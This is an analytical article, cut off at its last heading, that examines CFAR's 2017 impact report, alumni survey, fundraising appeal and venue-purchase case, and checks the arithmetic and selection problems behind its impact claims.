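# CFAR's 2017 impact retrospective and year-end fundraiser

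## What CFAR was and what it ran in 2017

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in Berkeley, California, in 2012, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In December 2017 CFAR's staff published a review of their year, a study of what former participants went on to do, an appeal for donations and an update on a building they hoped to buy. They argued that CFAR's alumni were doing valuable work on the risks from advanced AI, partly because of CFAR, and that about $740,000 from individual donors would let CFAR bring about far more of it.

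### From general rationality to AI risk

Dan Keys, CFAR's research analyst, described its founding vision in the 2017 impact report. CFAR would develop an art of rationality and train people in it, and some of those people would then be more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. The founders left open, at least officially, which problems those were.

CFAR had ties to AI safety work from the start. Salamon had worked since 2008 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR to 2011, when she volunteered to work on a problem that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky kept running into: people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. The two organizations stayed close, and in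 2015 and 2016 CFAR ran a summer fellowship at MIRI's request. The first appears to have helped MIRI recruit researchers.

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, posted on the rationality forum LessWrong on December 3, 2016, Salamon (2016) wrote that work on AI safety was limited more by the quality of people's collective thinking than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to the fairly small groups working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and would not promote its own opinions about AI. She had in mind AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing a career, and people with a serious interest in rationality itself. Workshops for a general audience would continue. Salamon told a commenter that this was partly because CFAR valued an independent community of people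 interested in rationality, and partly because it still needed the revenue.

Some supporters disliked the change. In a comment on CFAR's follow-up post of December 12, one donor expected to stop giving. The donor argued that staff who spent their days with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only reasoning methods that supported the worry. Another commenter planned to keep donating. In the post itself, Salamon conceded that Smith and Galef had joined in 2012 to build an organization with no preferred cause, and that she had handled this badly. Galef stepped down as president around the end of 2016. Salamon replaced her, and Pete Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director. The December 2017 documents therefore cover the first full year under both the new focus and the new leadership.

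### Where the money came from

CFAR took in around $1.5 million in 2017 from program revenue, donations and grants, Michaud wrote in CFAR's 2017 venue update. Its largest expense was payroll, followed by renting workshop venues, at almost $500,000.

CFAR's largest institutional funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,035,000 over two years. Of this, $915,000 was for workshops and organizational improvements, and $120,000 was for a pilot of EuroSPARC, an eight-day European summer program for mathematically gifted high school students. CFAR planned to spend $360,000 a year on the improvements, which included higher salaries, a dedicated operations hire and outside accountants. Another $100,000 would pay for workshop scholarships.

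Open Philanthropy was interested mainly in CFAR's workshops as a route into effective altruism, and it thought CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people toward work on AI risk. But it judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected of grantees. In deciding whether to renew its grant, it would look at milestones CFAR had set for itself, including publishing metrics of its impact, sending supporters quarterly updates, and putting annual reviews and plans on its website. CFAR's publications in 2017 largely matched that list. They helped donors decide whether to give, and they also bore on whether CFAR's biggest grant would continue.

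### The four documents

All four are dated December 16, 2017, in CFAR's *Updates Archive*. Smith wrote the retrospective, which covers what CFAR did during the year. Keys wrote the impact report, which addresses the harder question of what effect CFAR's alumni have on the world, and on AI risk in particular, that they would not have had without CFAR. Michaud wrote the fundraising appeal, which sets out what CFAR would run in 2018 if it had enough money, and the venue update, which explains how close CFAR was to owning a permanent site and what that would save. Smith, Keys and Michaud were all on CFAR's staff, so the figures in these documents are CFAR's own. Michaud's 2017 quarterly newsletters to alumni cover much that the retrospective leaves out.

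### Mainline workshops and special programs

CFAR mostly taught newcomers through the mainline workshop, its standard introductory course. A 2019 copy of CFAR's website, *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, describes a four-and-a-half-day retreat with training in forming accurate beliefs, handling intellectual disagreement, sorting out one's own motives and getting things done. Participants usually paid, and a commenter on CFAR's LessWrong copy of the retrospective put the fee at $4,000.

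A special program served a selected group and was usually free, because CFAR wanted the strongest candidates whether or not they could afford a fee. Michaud explained in CFAR's 2017 fundraising appeal that such programs also took more time and effort to run. Mainline workshops brought in money, but donors had to fund the free programs, so CFAR would need to raise more as it shifted toward them.

The meaning of "special" programs varied between documents, which affects any comparison of them. Keys used the term for programs focused on AI: the summer fellowship, a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy (WAISS) for people who wanted to work on AI safety without doing technical research, and a September 2016 program for machine learning researchers. Michaud used it more loosely. His draft schedule for 2018 listed 27 programs, and he classed about 89% of them as special, a share he could reach only by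 including advanced workshops for existing alumni. Michaud put special programs at about 20% of what CFAR had historically run, whereas Keys estimated that about one program in nine had included a focus on AI safety.

### The year's programs

CFAR began 2017 with a stress test of its mainline workshops. It was considering a future in which it might run one or two a month, and the staff wanted to see if they could manage that pace. They also had a dozen alumni in a new instructor training program who needed practice. CFAR planned six workshops in quick succession from February to May and ran five. Michaud wrote in CFAR's first-quarter 2017 newsletter that the operations team could have handled a sixth, but outreach, which was mostly his own job, hadn't found enough people to attend it. Six workshops meant filling almost 200 seats in three months, he wrote, when CFAR had historically filled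 about 170 in a year.

The five workshops averaged 23.3 participants, compared with a historical average of 26.4, according to CFAR's second-quarter 2017 newsletter. That makes about 117 people. Participants rated the workshops 9.19 on average, almost the same as the long-run 9.20, so the faster pace did not noticeably hurt satisfaction. Recruitment was the weak point, and a larger program would strain it further.

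In June the twelve new instructors ran a workshop in Seattle without supervision, handling the outreach, logistics and curriculum as well as the teaching. Eighteen participants rated it 9.33 overall, a little above CFAR's average. In this one small group, the classes scored 8.22, about one standard deviation below the usual 8.57, while time spent with staff outside class scored 9.53, above the usual 9.14. Michaud considered the workshop a huge success for the training program, which gave CFAR a reserve of people who could teach.

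Staff and some of the new instructors then spent several days trying to rebuild the curriculum from scratch. Smith wrote in CFAR's 2017 retrospective that this changed very little about the mainline workshop, but that much of the new material went into Tier II, a sequel for alumni. CFAR ran Tier II in mid-July and again in early December. In July, Michaud's first impression was that it had been a big success. Smith was more guarded in December. He had found the workshops fun and thought participants were getting something from them, but he thought Tier II was not yet as reliably coherent as the introductory course.

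In August, Smith led a three-day workshop for 14 people just before Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. CFAR collected little follow-up data on the participants. That month CFAR also helped to run SPARC, the Californian summer program on which EuroSPARC was modeled, as it had every year since 2012. EuroSPARC, renamed ESPR, took place in London, and the annual alumni reunion was in the middle of the month.

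The AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP), CFAR's largest AI program of 2017, took up nearly all of September. It succeeded the fellowship CFAR had run for MIRI and prepared people who might do technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. MIRI did not need the program that year, but CFAR ran it anyway to get better at helping people work on AI risk. The year-end appeal gave donors no results from the program. Smith thought in December that it was too early to judge the effect, and the alumni survey behind the impact report had gone out in June, three months before the fellows arrived.

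Three more mainline workshops followed in October, two in Prague and one at CFAR's usual venue in California. In July, CFAR was still about ten people short of the number it needed for a second Prague workshop. Local effective altruists found the venue and handled the logistics, and Smith, who normally had difficulty with distant workshops, had a very easy time.

In November CFAR and several MIRI researchers spent five days together, hoping to learn from each other. CFAR studied how people make decisions, while MIRI worked from mathematical models of agents. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, noticed that several of CFAR's techniques deal with a conflict similar to one MIRI studies. MIRI's researchers ask how far a very capable AI should be free to act when it disagrees with its creators. The CFAR techniques deal with conflict inside one person, who has made a commitment and later,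 knowing more, wants to drop it. This idea contributed to the December Tier II workshop. Smith had little sense of what MIRI had gained from the meeting.

The retrospective omits some of what CFAR ran in 2017. In the first quarter alone, CFAR also held a weekend workshop on AI safety and timelines, a small workshop on operations skills, two training workshops for the new instructors and a winter edition of SPARC. Sabien had also begun an experiment to test whether attending a workshop does more than reading CFAR's handbook. People who had never attended a workshop read the handbook and filled in the same surveys as workshop participants. At least 24 people had started by April, but none of the December documents includes results.

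### Counting programs and people

In a note at the end of the retrospective, Michaud reported 275 new alumni in 2017, up from 167 in 2016. He called this a 61% increase in throughput, CFAR's word for the number of new participants it serves in a year, but those numbers give 65%. He may have used a slightly different count for 2016 (about 171 would give 61%), but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

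Michaud counted 18 programs in the venue update and 12 in the fundraising appeal. The count of 18 covers every "major program", including alumni programs such as Tier II. It fits his remark in the retrospective that CFAR ran a major program more often than every three weeks, since 18 in a year is one every 2.9 weeks. The count of 12 covers only programs for people who had never been through a CFAR program. It fits the attendance total, since 12 programs at the appeal's average of around 23 participants come to 276, close to the 275 new alumni.

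CFAR did not publish a list of either set. Nine mainline workshops (five in the sprint, one in Seattle and three in October) and AISFP account for 10 of the 12. The other two could be the summer programs for high school students, the workshop before the EA conference or the AI weekend early in the year. The other six of the 18 presumably include both Tier II workshops and some of the instructor training.

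These figures all measure activity. A participant who changed nothing afterward counts toward the 275 as much as one who left a job to work on AI safety, and a high rating shows only that people were glad they came. The figures do show that CFAR could run many more programs than it had the year before, with somewhat smaller groups in the sprint and no visible drop in satisfaction.

CFAR's 2017 work did not include AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), the workshops it later ran with MIRI. The name does not appear in the four December documents or in CFAR's fourth-quarter newsletter of 2017, which Michaud sent out a week later. The newsletter listed an introductory workshop for late January, a few days of staff practice in thinking about existential risk, and other workshops whose details were not yet settled. Timelines Wiki dates the first AIRCS workshop to February 2018.

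## How CFAR measured its effect on alumni careers

To estimate how much of the alumni's work would not have happened without CFAR, Dan Keys used a survey of all alumni and interviews with a few whose work CFAR thought especially valuable. *Metrics and Milestones*, part of CFAR's proposal to Open Philanthropy, had called for clear measures, within six months of the grant, of whether CFAR was making people more competent and directing them toward important problems.

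### The alumni survey

CFAR sent the survey in May 2016 and an updated version with more prompts for written answers in June 2017. Alumni reported whether CFAR had led them to do more good in the world, and those who thought so described what had changed and what part CFAR had played. Staff then read each response and judged whether the person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact" (IEI).

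A career path could qualify based on what the person might achieve later, as long as they were taking concrete steps. Donors had to meet a firmer threshold, either giving at least $5,000 to effective charities or planning to give 5% of their income. Under the $5,000 threshold, a donor had to have given that much, that much more than before, and that much more than they would have without CFAR. Bank statements could confirm the first two, but CFAR relied mostly on donors' own accounts to estimate the third.

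CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017, and it counted 159 of them, or 18%, as having an IEI. It sorted them by their main type of work:

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations to EA organizations or causes | 32 |
| Technical AI safety career path, with no job or track record in the field yet | 28 |
| EA career path, outside technical AI safety and EA organizations | 27 |
| Work with an EA or AI organization other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
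| Leading EA, rationality or AI groups and events | 17 |
| Work at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Work with CFAR or the summer programs SPARC and ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The two groups most relevant to a claim about AI risk are the 28 people on a technical career path, who were still preparing, and the 15 who had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it. Some of the 19 at other organizations also worked on AI, but it is unclear how many, because CFAR put DeepMind and OpenAI in the same category as charities such as GiveWell. The count of 13 who went to work with CFAR or its summer programs partly reflects CFAR's own hiring.

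The 18% also depends on the choice of denominator. About half of the 894 alumni never filled in the survey, and including them in the denominator counts nearly all of them as having no increase. Dividing the 159 by the roughly 447 who answered gives about 36%. CFAR marked around a quarter of the respondents as having no IEI only because they had written too little to judge, and excluding them raises the rate to about 47%. (Both rates are slightly too high if the few alumni whom CFAR added to the count after conversations had not answered the survey.) People with a good story about CFAR are probably more willing to fill in its survey, so the 47% should not be applied to those who didn't respond. On CFAR's own criteria, the true share was probably between 18% and 47%, but all of these figures depend on CFAR having judged its own role correctly.

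### Interviews with 22 alumni

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for a 20-minute interview. It favored people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom it could plausibly have influenced, and left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two did not respond or did not want a profile. CFAR dropped another five because it did not seem to have affected their paths much, leaving 22.

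Staff had chosen 27 people for whom a CFAR effect seemed plausible, and on a closer look they decided that CFAR hadn't had much effect in five of those cases. Most of the 159 alumni in the survey count never went through that kind of questioning.

Interviewers spent most of the time on CFAR's role. They asked what "counterfactual you", a version of the person who had never encountered CFAR, would be doing. CFAR chose this wording so that politeness would lower its apparent impact rather than raise it. People tend to agree when asked whether CFAR made a difference, but if the question is about their counterfactual self, they tend to say they would be doing valuable things anyway. Interviewers also asked about other influences and pressed for specifics, such as which workshop conversation had mattered. CFAR then wrote a profile of about two pages and sent it to the alum to check.

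CFAR kept these profiles private but illustrated them with an older case study, of Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had done some research with MIRI while she was a student at the University of Vienna. MIRI's staff had discussed hiring her full-time, but she held back, for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member. They used techniques such as goal factoring, in which a person lists the goals an activity serves and looks for other ways to meet them. Fallenstein worked out why leaving her PhD program felt so bad, realized she could fix the drawbacks, and made plans to join MIRI. She became its first major research hire after it decided to concentrate on technical work, and led one of its two research agendas. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, credited her with much of the success of that change.

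This is fairly good evidence for a story of its kind, because the obstacle was specific and the conversation came just before the decision. But MIRI already wanted Fallenstein, and she already worked with it. She might have overcome her reluctance some other way, perhaps a year later, and CFAR published no estimate of how likely that was. Other alumni did give estimates in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, which CFAR (2017) published that January. Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%. His colleague Jessica Taylor gave a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. A third MIRI researcher, Scott Garrabrant, guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have arrived half a year later. Each person like this adds one whole success to the IEI count.

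Staff tried to be more exact with the 22 profiles. To judge how much a person's work was worth, they asked how replaceable the person was and how large a donation the employer would have valued as much as the hire. Separately, they asked what percentage of the credit CFAR deserved. They were less sure about the value of the work than about CFAR's share of the credit. They judged that 13 of the 22 people had an increase in expected impact at least comparable to the value of a new hire at an EA organization. CFAR did not publish the percentages or the individual ratings.

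Ten of the 22 were included mainly for past or current work and 12 mainly for what CFAR expected them to do. By field, 12 worked directly on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles, and the other ten worked in the EA community, for example on career advice or on LessWrong. All 12 in AI safety had known of the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. So if CFAR changed their careers, it did so by helping people who already knew about AI risk to move faster, choose better or work more effectively. Many of them described this kind of help. Some had become more willing to consider unconventional steps, such as graduating early, and some could now take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed.

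### Where the 3.3 ratio came from

CFAR's staff scored the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10 so that Keys could compare programs, and called the result a weighted IEI. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours also used this scale. Average scores were highest for alumni at MIRI and at EA or AI organizations, and lowest for donors and the "other" group.

Keys thought the scores helped only a little, because impact seemed to vary by more than a factor of 100, the full width of the scale, and whether one exceptional person was rated 10, 80 or 200 would greatly affect the total. 80,000 Hours had the same difficulty. In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), it began to use ratings of 100 and 1,000 for the career changes it had influenced. Its total for the year was double that of 2016 with those ratings and 31% higher without them.

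On the capped scale, a participant in one of CFAR's special AI programs had roughly 3.3 times as much weighted IEI as a participant in a mainline workshop. Many alumni had attended more than one program, and CFAR had no easy way to tell which to credit, so Keys calculated the ratio in two ways, and 3.3 is the average of the results. He got 3.7 by giving full credit for a person's score to every program they had attended, and 2.9 by crediting only the first. Suppose an alum with a score of 10 attended a mainline workshop and later the summer fellowship. The first method gives 10 points to each program, while the second gives 10 to the workshop and none to the fellowship.

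Keys did not give the number of people in each group or a margin of error. Because the scale is so wide, a few high scores in a small program could change the ratio a lot.

The larger difficulty is that the AI programs admitted different people. The summer fellowship was for prospective AI safety researchers, who would have entered the field more often than mainline participants even if CFAR had taught them nothing. Staff also tended to score that kind of work highly. The third criterion, that CFAR had played a significant role, should have excluded anyone who would have made the same move anyway, but staff had to judge this from what alumni told them.

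Another of Keys's results gives some idea of how strong such a selection effect could be. Among alumni involved in the EA or rationality communities before CFAR, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of the rest, a ratio of 2.3. If nearly everyone in the AI programs came from those communities, admissions could account for much of the 3.3 ratio.

Even then, the AI programs could still be a good investment. If CFAR had the same effect on everyone it taught, it would reduce AI risk more by teaching people whose careers affect that risk, as long as it could find more of them. But if the participants would have taken the same jobs without CFAR, teaching them had no such advantage. The survey data are not enough to tell which case is true.

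Keys gave a similar warning about his other predictors. Of the alumni with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the other respondents, and 29% had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, also compared with 7%. He pointed out that people who are especially excited about rationality and EA might do all these things and also end up having more impact. The same caution applies to attending a special program, and to his finding that four of the nine technical AI safety researchers he profiled had gained most from an AI-focused program, even though CFAR ran few of them.

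CFAR used the 3.3 ratio in its fundraising appeal to forecast its impact in 2018, and called it conservative because scores were capped. The cap may well have hidden some very large successes, but it does not correct for selection, which would make the ratio too high.

### Objections to the measure

A commenter on LessWrong complained that CFAR had left the unreliability of self-reports off its list of limitations, and thought there was a good chance CFAR was relying too heavily on the numbers. The criticism was fair, at least for the survey. The interviewers had tried to counter flattering answers, but they still relied on people's memories and guesses.

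An earlier study by Keys also lacked a control group. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared the answers that 135 participants gave shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. It found modest gains on measures such as conscientiousness and life satisfaction, but no change in income or hours worked. Keys examined at length whether biased self-reports, dropouts or ordinary personal growth could explain the gains, and concluded that growth alone probably did not.

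*No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a later LessWrong post, objected that the IEI relied on people's retrospective stories about what had changed, and that CFAR had invented the measure itself, which made it hard to compare CFAR with anything else. The post proposed giving standard tests of personality and abstract reasoning before and after each workshop. Keys replied that CFAR still collected standard psychological measures, but that the 2017 report was about alumni's effect on the world, and a rise in average conscientiousness seemed less relevant to that. He was right that a personality test would not show whether anyone had changed careers, but that does not answer the objection to relying on retrospective stories.

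In *The Story CFAR*, a post explaining a $4,000 gift in December 2017, one donor noted that 151 of the 159 IEIs were for donating to, working for or organizing around EA and rationalist causes. The donor worried that if CFAR presented this number to effective altruists as its success, its workshops might gradually turn into a way of selling those causes. The post cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. CFAR had given assurances that instructors stayed well away from the measurements, and the donor had no better measure to suggest.

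CFAR also noted that, because it had interviewed only successful alumni, it would tend to miss anyone who might have done more useful work without CFAR. It found its influence easier to judge when people changed careers than when they got better at what they already did, and it could not say how well its 2016 program for machine learning researchers had worked. It acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to evaluate an analysis based on private profiles. This was perhaps the most serious problem for donors, because only CFAR's staff could examine its best evidence, the cases of the 13 alumni worth at least a new hire.

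On the EA Forum, a reader asked Salamon how strict the threshold was for saying that CFAR had "affected" an alum, and whether to expect another 22 very high-impact alumni in the coming year. The impact report only partly answers the first question. CFAR defined a "significant role" numerically for donors but not for anyone else, and gave no cutoff for the interviews. The 22 came from 894 alumni over about five years, or one in 41. At that rate, the 275 new alumni of 2017 would produce about seven, probably over several years. The true rate could be higher, since CFAR did not try to profile every successful alum, and more AI programs might raise it further, but nothing in the report supports expecting 22 in a single year.

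### The missing comparison group

Most of these problems would have been smaller if CFAR had also followed similar people who never attended. Programs of this kind still rarely do this. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programs, not including CFAR, and found that none had published a comparison group. Every program that mentioned a counterfactual had relied on asking participants what would have happened without it. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only two published caveats alongside their headline figure. CFAR's 2017 report did both, though it gave only a rough response rate, so on these points it was better than most of the programs in the audit.

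The auditor suspected that some programs' measured results reflected whom they admitted rather than the programs' effect. At MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with AI safety mentors, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated may well have entered the field anyway. The auditor also asked whether someone equally good would have filled an alum's job if the alum had not. CFAR had at least looked into this for its January 2017 case studies. Soares told CFAR that if one of the researchers who joined MIRI between 2013 and 2016 had not done so, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than a different researcher.

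As a remedy, the auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares the applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Selective programs score their applicants and admit those above some cutoff. Scores are noisy, so people just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able and motivated, and any sharp difference in what they do later is probably due to the program. If, for example, 60% of those just above the cutoff work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, compared with 40% of those just below, the estimated effect at the cutoff is 20 percentage points. An evaluator can find most of the outcomes in public sources without a survey, though a program would need a legal basis, such as consent, for using old application data. Most cohorts are too small to analyze alone, so the auditor suggested pooling several programs.

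Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the program's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He also resisted another commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one cohort partly at random. He said that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he thought too few years remained before very advanced AI to risk a weaker cohort. The auditor answered that a study of past applicants would require nothing from mentors and could also measure speed by recording how long each person took to find a first job. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

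A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that none of those three is near the cutoff. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, but agreed that the design measures only the effect at the margin. It can help a funder decide whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60, but is less useful for deciding whether the program should exist. This would also have limited its value to CFAR, because CFAR believed that its alumni differed enormously in impact.

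When LessWrong readers criticized the 2015 study for lacking a control group, Keys told them that CFAR had considered surveying people it had turned down for workshops but decided against it. In 2012, CFAR had admitted some applicants at random, but the trial was small and CFAR did not write up the full results at the time, which Keys later called a mistake. Keys ruled out random admissions for the 2015 study because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Surveying rejected applicants would have avoided this problem, since CFAR was already turning them away.

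## The funding target, the reasoning behind it and what was raised

Pete Michaud used the 3.3 ratio from the alumni data to forecast what CFAR could do in 2018. In CFAR's fundraising appeal, he told donors that with enough money and a permanent venue, CFAR could increase its impact by about 275% in a year. By his own figures, the increase would be 175%, and counting programs more consistently lowers it further.

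### The impact forecast

Michaud set the average impact of a mainline workshop at 1, so a special program counted as 3.3. He treated 20% of CFAR's past programs as special, which made the average program worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46. In his draft schedule for 2018, 24 of 27 programs (89%) were special, and he put the new average at 3.02, slightly below the roughly 3.04 that these figures give. Dividing 3.02 by 1.46 gave him 2.07. He also expected to run 16 programs for newcomers, up from 12, so he multiplied by 1.33 and got 2.75.

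A result of 2.75 means 2.75 times the old impact, which is an increase of 175%, but Michaud described it as an increase of 275%. He made the same mistake with impact per participant, which he said would grow by around 210%, although by his figures it would roughly double. Elsewhere in the appeal he correctly wrote that impact would increase "almost threefold".

A less obvious problem is that the 24 special programs for 2018 included nine advanced workshops for alumni. If such programs count as special, about half of CFAR's 18 major programs in 2017 were special, not 20%. He also calculated the average over all 27 programs but took the growth rate from newcomer programs alone.

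The table applies one definition to both years in three different ways. The unit for the totals is one mainline workshop, and the 2017 figures are approximate.

| Programs counted | 2017 | 2018 plan | 2018 relative to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major programs, with alumni programs as special | 18, of which 9 special: 38.7 | 27, of which 24 special: 82.2 | 2.1 |
| All major programs, with only AISFP and WAISS-type programs as special | 18, of which 2 special: 22.6 | 27, of which 8 special: 45.4 | 2.0 |
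| Newcomer programs only, with all but mainline workshops as special | 12, of which 3 special: 18.9 | 16, of which 14 special: 48.2 | 2.6 |

The second row uses Keys's estimate that one in nine past programs was an AI program. By any of these counts, CFAR was planning for two to two and a half times the impact of 2017, provided that the 3.3 ratio was right and applied to the new programs.

Only eight of the 24 special programs (one summer fellowship and seven strategy workshops) were clearly of the AI-focused kind that Keys had measured. Michaud acknowledged in a footnote that he had grouped these with unproven programs, such as a workshop on modeling existential risk. He guessed that the unproven ones would be worth about 3 instead of 3.3, which lowered the 207% figure only to 205%. That guess was generous for programs that CFAR had no results from. For the nine alumni workshops, he relied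 on data showing that people who went further with CFAR's material had more impact, but this may only show that the keenest alumni came back.

He also applied a per-participant ratio to whole programs, reasoning that all programs were about the same size. CFAR's programs averaged around 23 people, but by his account its largest special programs were about that size, so the typical special program was probably smaller.

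Michaud considered whether the seventh strategy workshop of the year would be as good as the first, since the best candidates might already have attended. He argued that CFAR could not easily tell in advance who the best candidates were, and that its staff would get better at running the workshop with practice. He thought these effects roughly cancelled out, but suggested that a skeptical reader might multiply the impact estimates by about 0.8, which would reduce 2.75 to 2.2. Seven workshops of 23 people would need about 160 participants who wanted to work on AI safety outside technical research, and CFAR had failed to fill a sixth mainline workshop that spring. Michaud expected recruitment to be much easier for free programs. This seems plausible, but finding people as promising as the earlier participants would be harder than filling the places.

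The 3.3 ratio matters more than any of this. If special programs were only twice as effective as mainline workshops, Michaud's formula would give 2.1. If they were more effective only because of who they admitted, changing the mix of programs would add nothing, leaving only the 33% growth in newcomer programs.

### How CFAR arrived at $740,000

The budget for the full schedule was $640,000 for payroll, $130,000 for office space and supplies, and $380,000 for running the programs. The total was $1.15 million, which Michaud rounded to $1.2 million. CFAR had applied for an institutional grant of at least $400,000, and he expected about $60,000 in profit from two mainline workshops. That left $740,000 to raise from individual donors, or $690,000 without the rounding.

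All of this assumed that CFAR would have its own venue. The budget included the running costs of a house but not the down payment. CFAR was seeking a separate large grant for that, so the plan depended on the grant as well as the $740,000 from donors. Without the house, Michaud expected about the same impact and number of participants as in 2017.

If donors gave only as much as the year before, CFAR would be about $340,000 short, which implies that the previous fundraiser had brought in around $400,000. Michaud wrote that CFAR would then run nine mainline workshops to earn money and about 11 special programs instead of 24. He estimated that this schedule would have 55% of the impact of the full one, which follows from his assumptions, under which the reduced schedule is worth 45.3 units and the full schedule 82.2.

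Michaud summed up the choice by saying that 28% more money than last year would bring 45% more impact, but both percentages are wrong. Raising $740,000 instead of $400,000 is an increase of 85%. The 28% appears to be the $340,000 difference as a share of the whole $1.2 million budget. The 45% is the impact CFAR would lose by dropping from the full schedule to the fallback, and moving the other way is a gain of about 82%. His percentages made impact seem to grow faster than donations, but on his own assumptions they grow at almost the same rate.

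The fallback figures also imply that CFAR expected each additional special program to cost only about $10,000, not counting staff time. Seven more mainline workshops, at a profit of $30,000 each, would cover $210,000 of the gap, so dropping 13 special programs would have to save the other $130,000.

The $30,000 profit looks optimistic. CFAR reported $306,313 in program income for 2017, when it ran nine mainline workshops, so each brought in at most about $34,000 before costs. A workshop with 23 people paying the full $4,000 would have brought in $92,000, so many participants must have paid much less. Michaud did specify that scholarships at the nine workshops would have to be limited, and a house would have made the workshops cheaper to run. But if they had earned less than he assumed, CFAR would have had to give up more special programs than he told donors if it missed the target.

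### The case for buying a house

CFAR had been looking for a permanent venue for over a year. By December 2017 it had agreed terms with the owners of the Bay Hill Mansion in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, and had checked the zoning, permits and structure. The only remaining step was to find the money, and Michaud warned in CFAR's venue update that the deal could still fall through at that point.

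In 2017, CFAR spent about $41,000 a month on rented venues, for around ten workshop days. Michaud expected a mortgage and maintenance on the house to cost about $10,000 a month, and possibly as little as $6,000, and CFAR could use the building every day. At the higher figure, CFAR would save $380,000 a year.

Michaud thought the true saving was closer to $600,000. He increased the $380,000 by 33% to allow for a larger number of workshops, then added $81,000 for staff time, because setting up and clearing away a rented venue took about 80 hours per workshop. This makes $586,000. The method is slightly off, since rent would grow with the number of workshops but a mortgage would not, and correcting it gives about $626,000. (The 33% is also hard to square with his count of 27 major programs, nine more than in 2017, which is a 50% increase.)

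For a donor, though, $380,000 was the more useful number, because most of the additional saving was rent CFAR would have paid for workshops it was not yet running. Even the $380,000 saving depended on the house replacing nearly all of CFAR's rentals, although two of the 2017 mainline workshops had taken place in Prague and one in Seattle. The figure also left out the down payment. Still, saving $380,000 a year would recover a gift of $800,000 in a little over two years, and CFAR would have a building it could sell. The venue was the strongest part of the appeal because a cheaper place to teach would help whatever CFAR taught there, so the case for it did not depend on the 3.3 ratio.

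### Fees or donations

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of CFAR's retrospective approved of buying a house but was puzzled by the plan to run only two mainline workshops. The commenter thought that if people would pay $4,000 to attend, CFAR should sell as many places as it could. They argued that teaching rationality widely was valuable even if each participant had less impact than someone at an AI workshop, and that a program that paid for itself could grow for years, unlike one that depended on donations.

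Another commenter had once agreed but now thought that needing to make a profit would distort CFAR's work, much as the pressure to publish distorts science. In this commenter's view, CFAR would be pushed, like the self-help industry, to market itself and seek corporate clients, and would end up looking for people with money instead of the people it was most important to teach. The first commenter answered that relying on donations would probably limit how much CFAR could raise, and that real independence comes from having a lot of money. The first commenter also said that if CFAR was concentrating on AI because it expected very advanced systems within 10 to 20 years, it should publish its reasons.

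Donors can distort an organization's work too, as some of CFAR's supporters had warned. But fees were not a realistic alternative to donations for 2018. To cover the $340,000 gap at $30,000 a workshop, CFAR would have needed more than 11 mainline workshops beyond the two it planned, and it had struggled to fill six in one spring. It already depended mainly on donors, with contributions making up 85% of its revenue in 2017 and program fees less than 15%, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018.

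Anna Salamon argued for donating to CFAR in the same discussion. She thought CFAR's impact was almost linear in the number of free programs it could run, because it could aim these at people likely to matter for AI risk. That number was roughly linear in donations, at least over the range donors might plausibly reach. If so, the last dollar of the $740,000 would do about as much good as the first.

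Salamon's claim matches the corrected version of Michaud's figures, in which 85% more in donations brings 82% more impact. The match doesn't independently support her claim, because Michaud had assumed that each additional program would be as good as earlier ones. Her second step, from donations to programs, was safer while CFAR had spare staff time and a cheap venue. The first step required a steady supply of equally promising participants, whom CFAR would influence as much as it had influenced earlier ones.

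### What CFAR raised and what it spent

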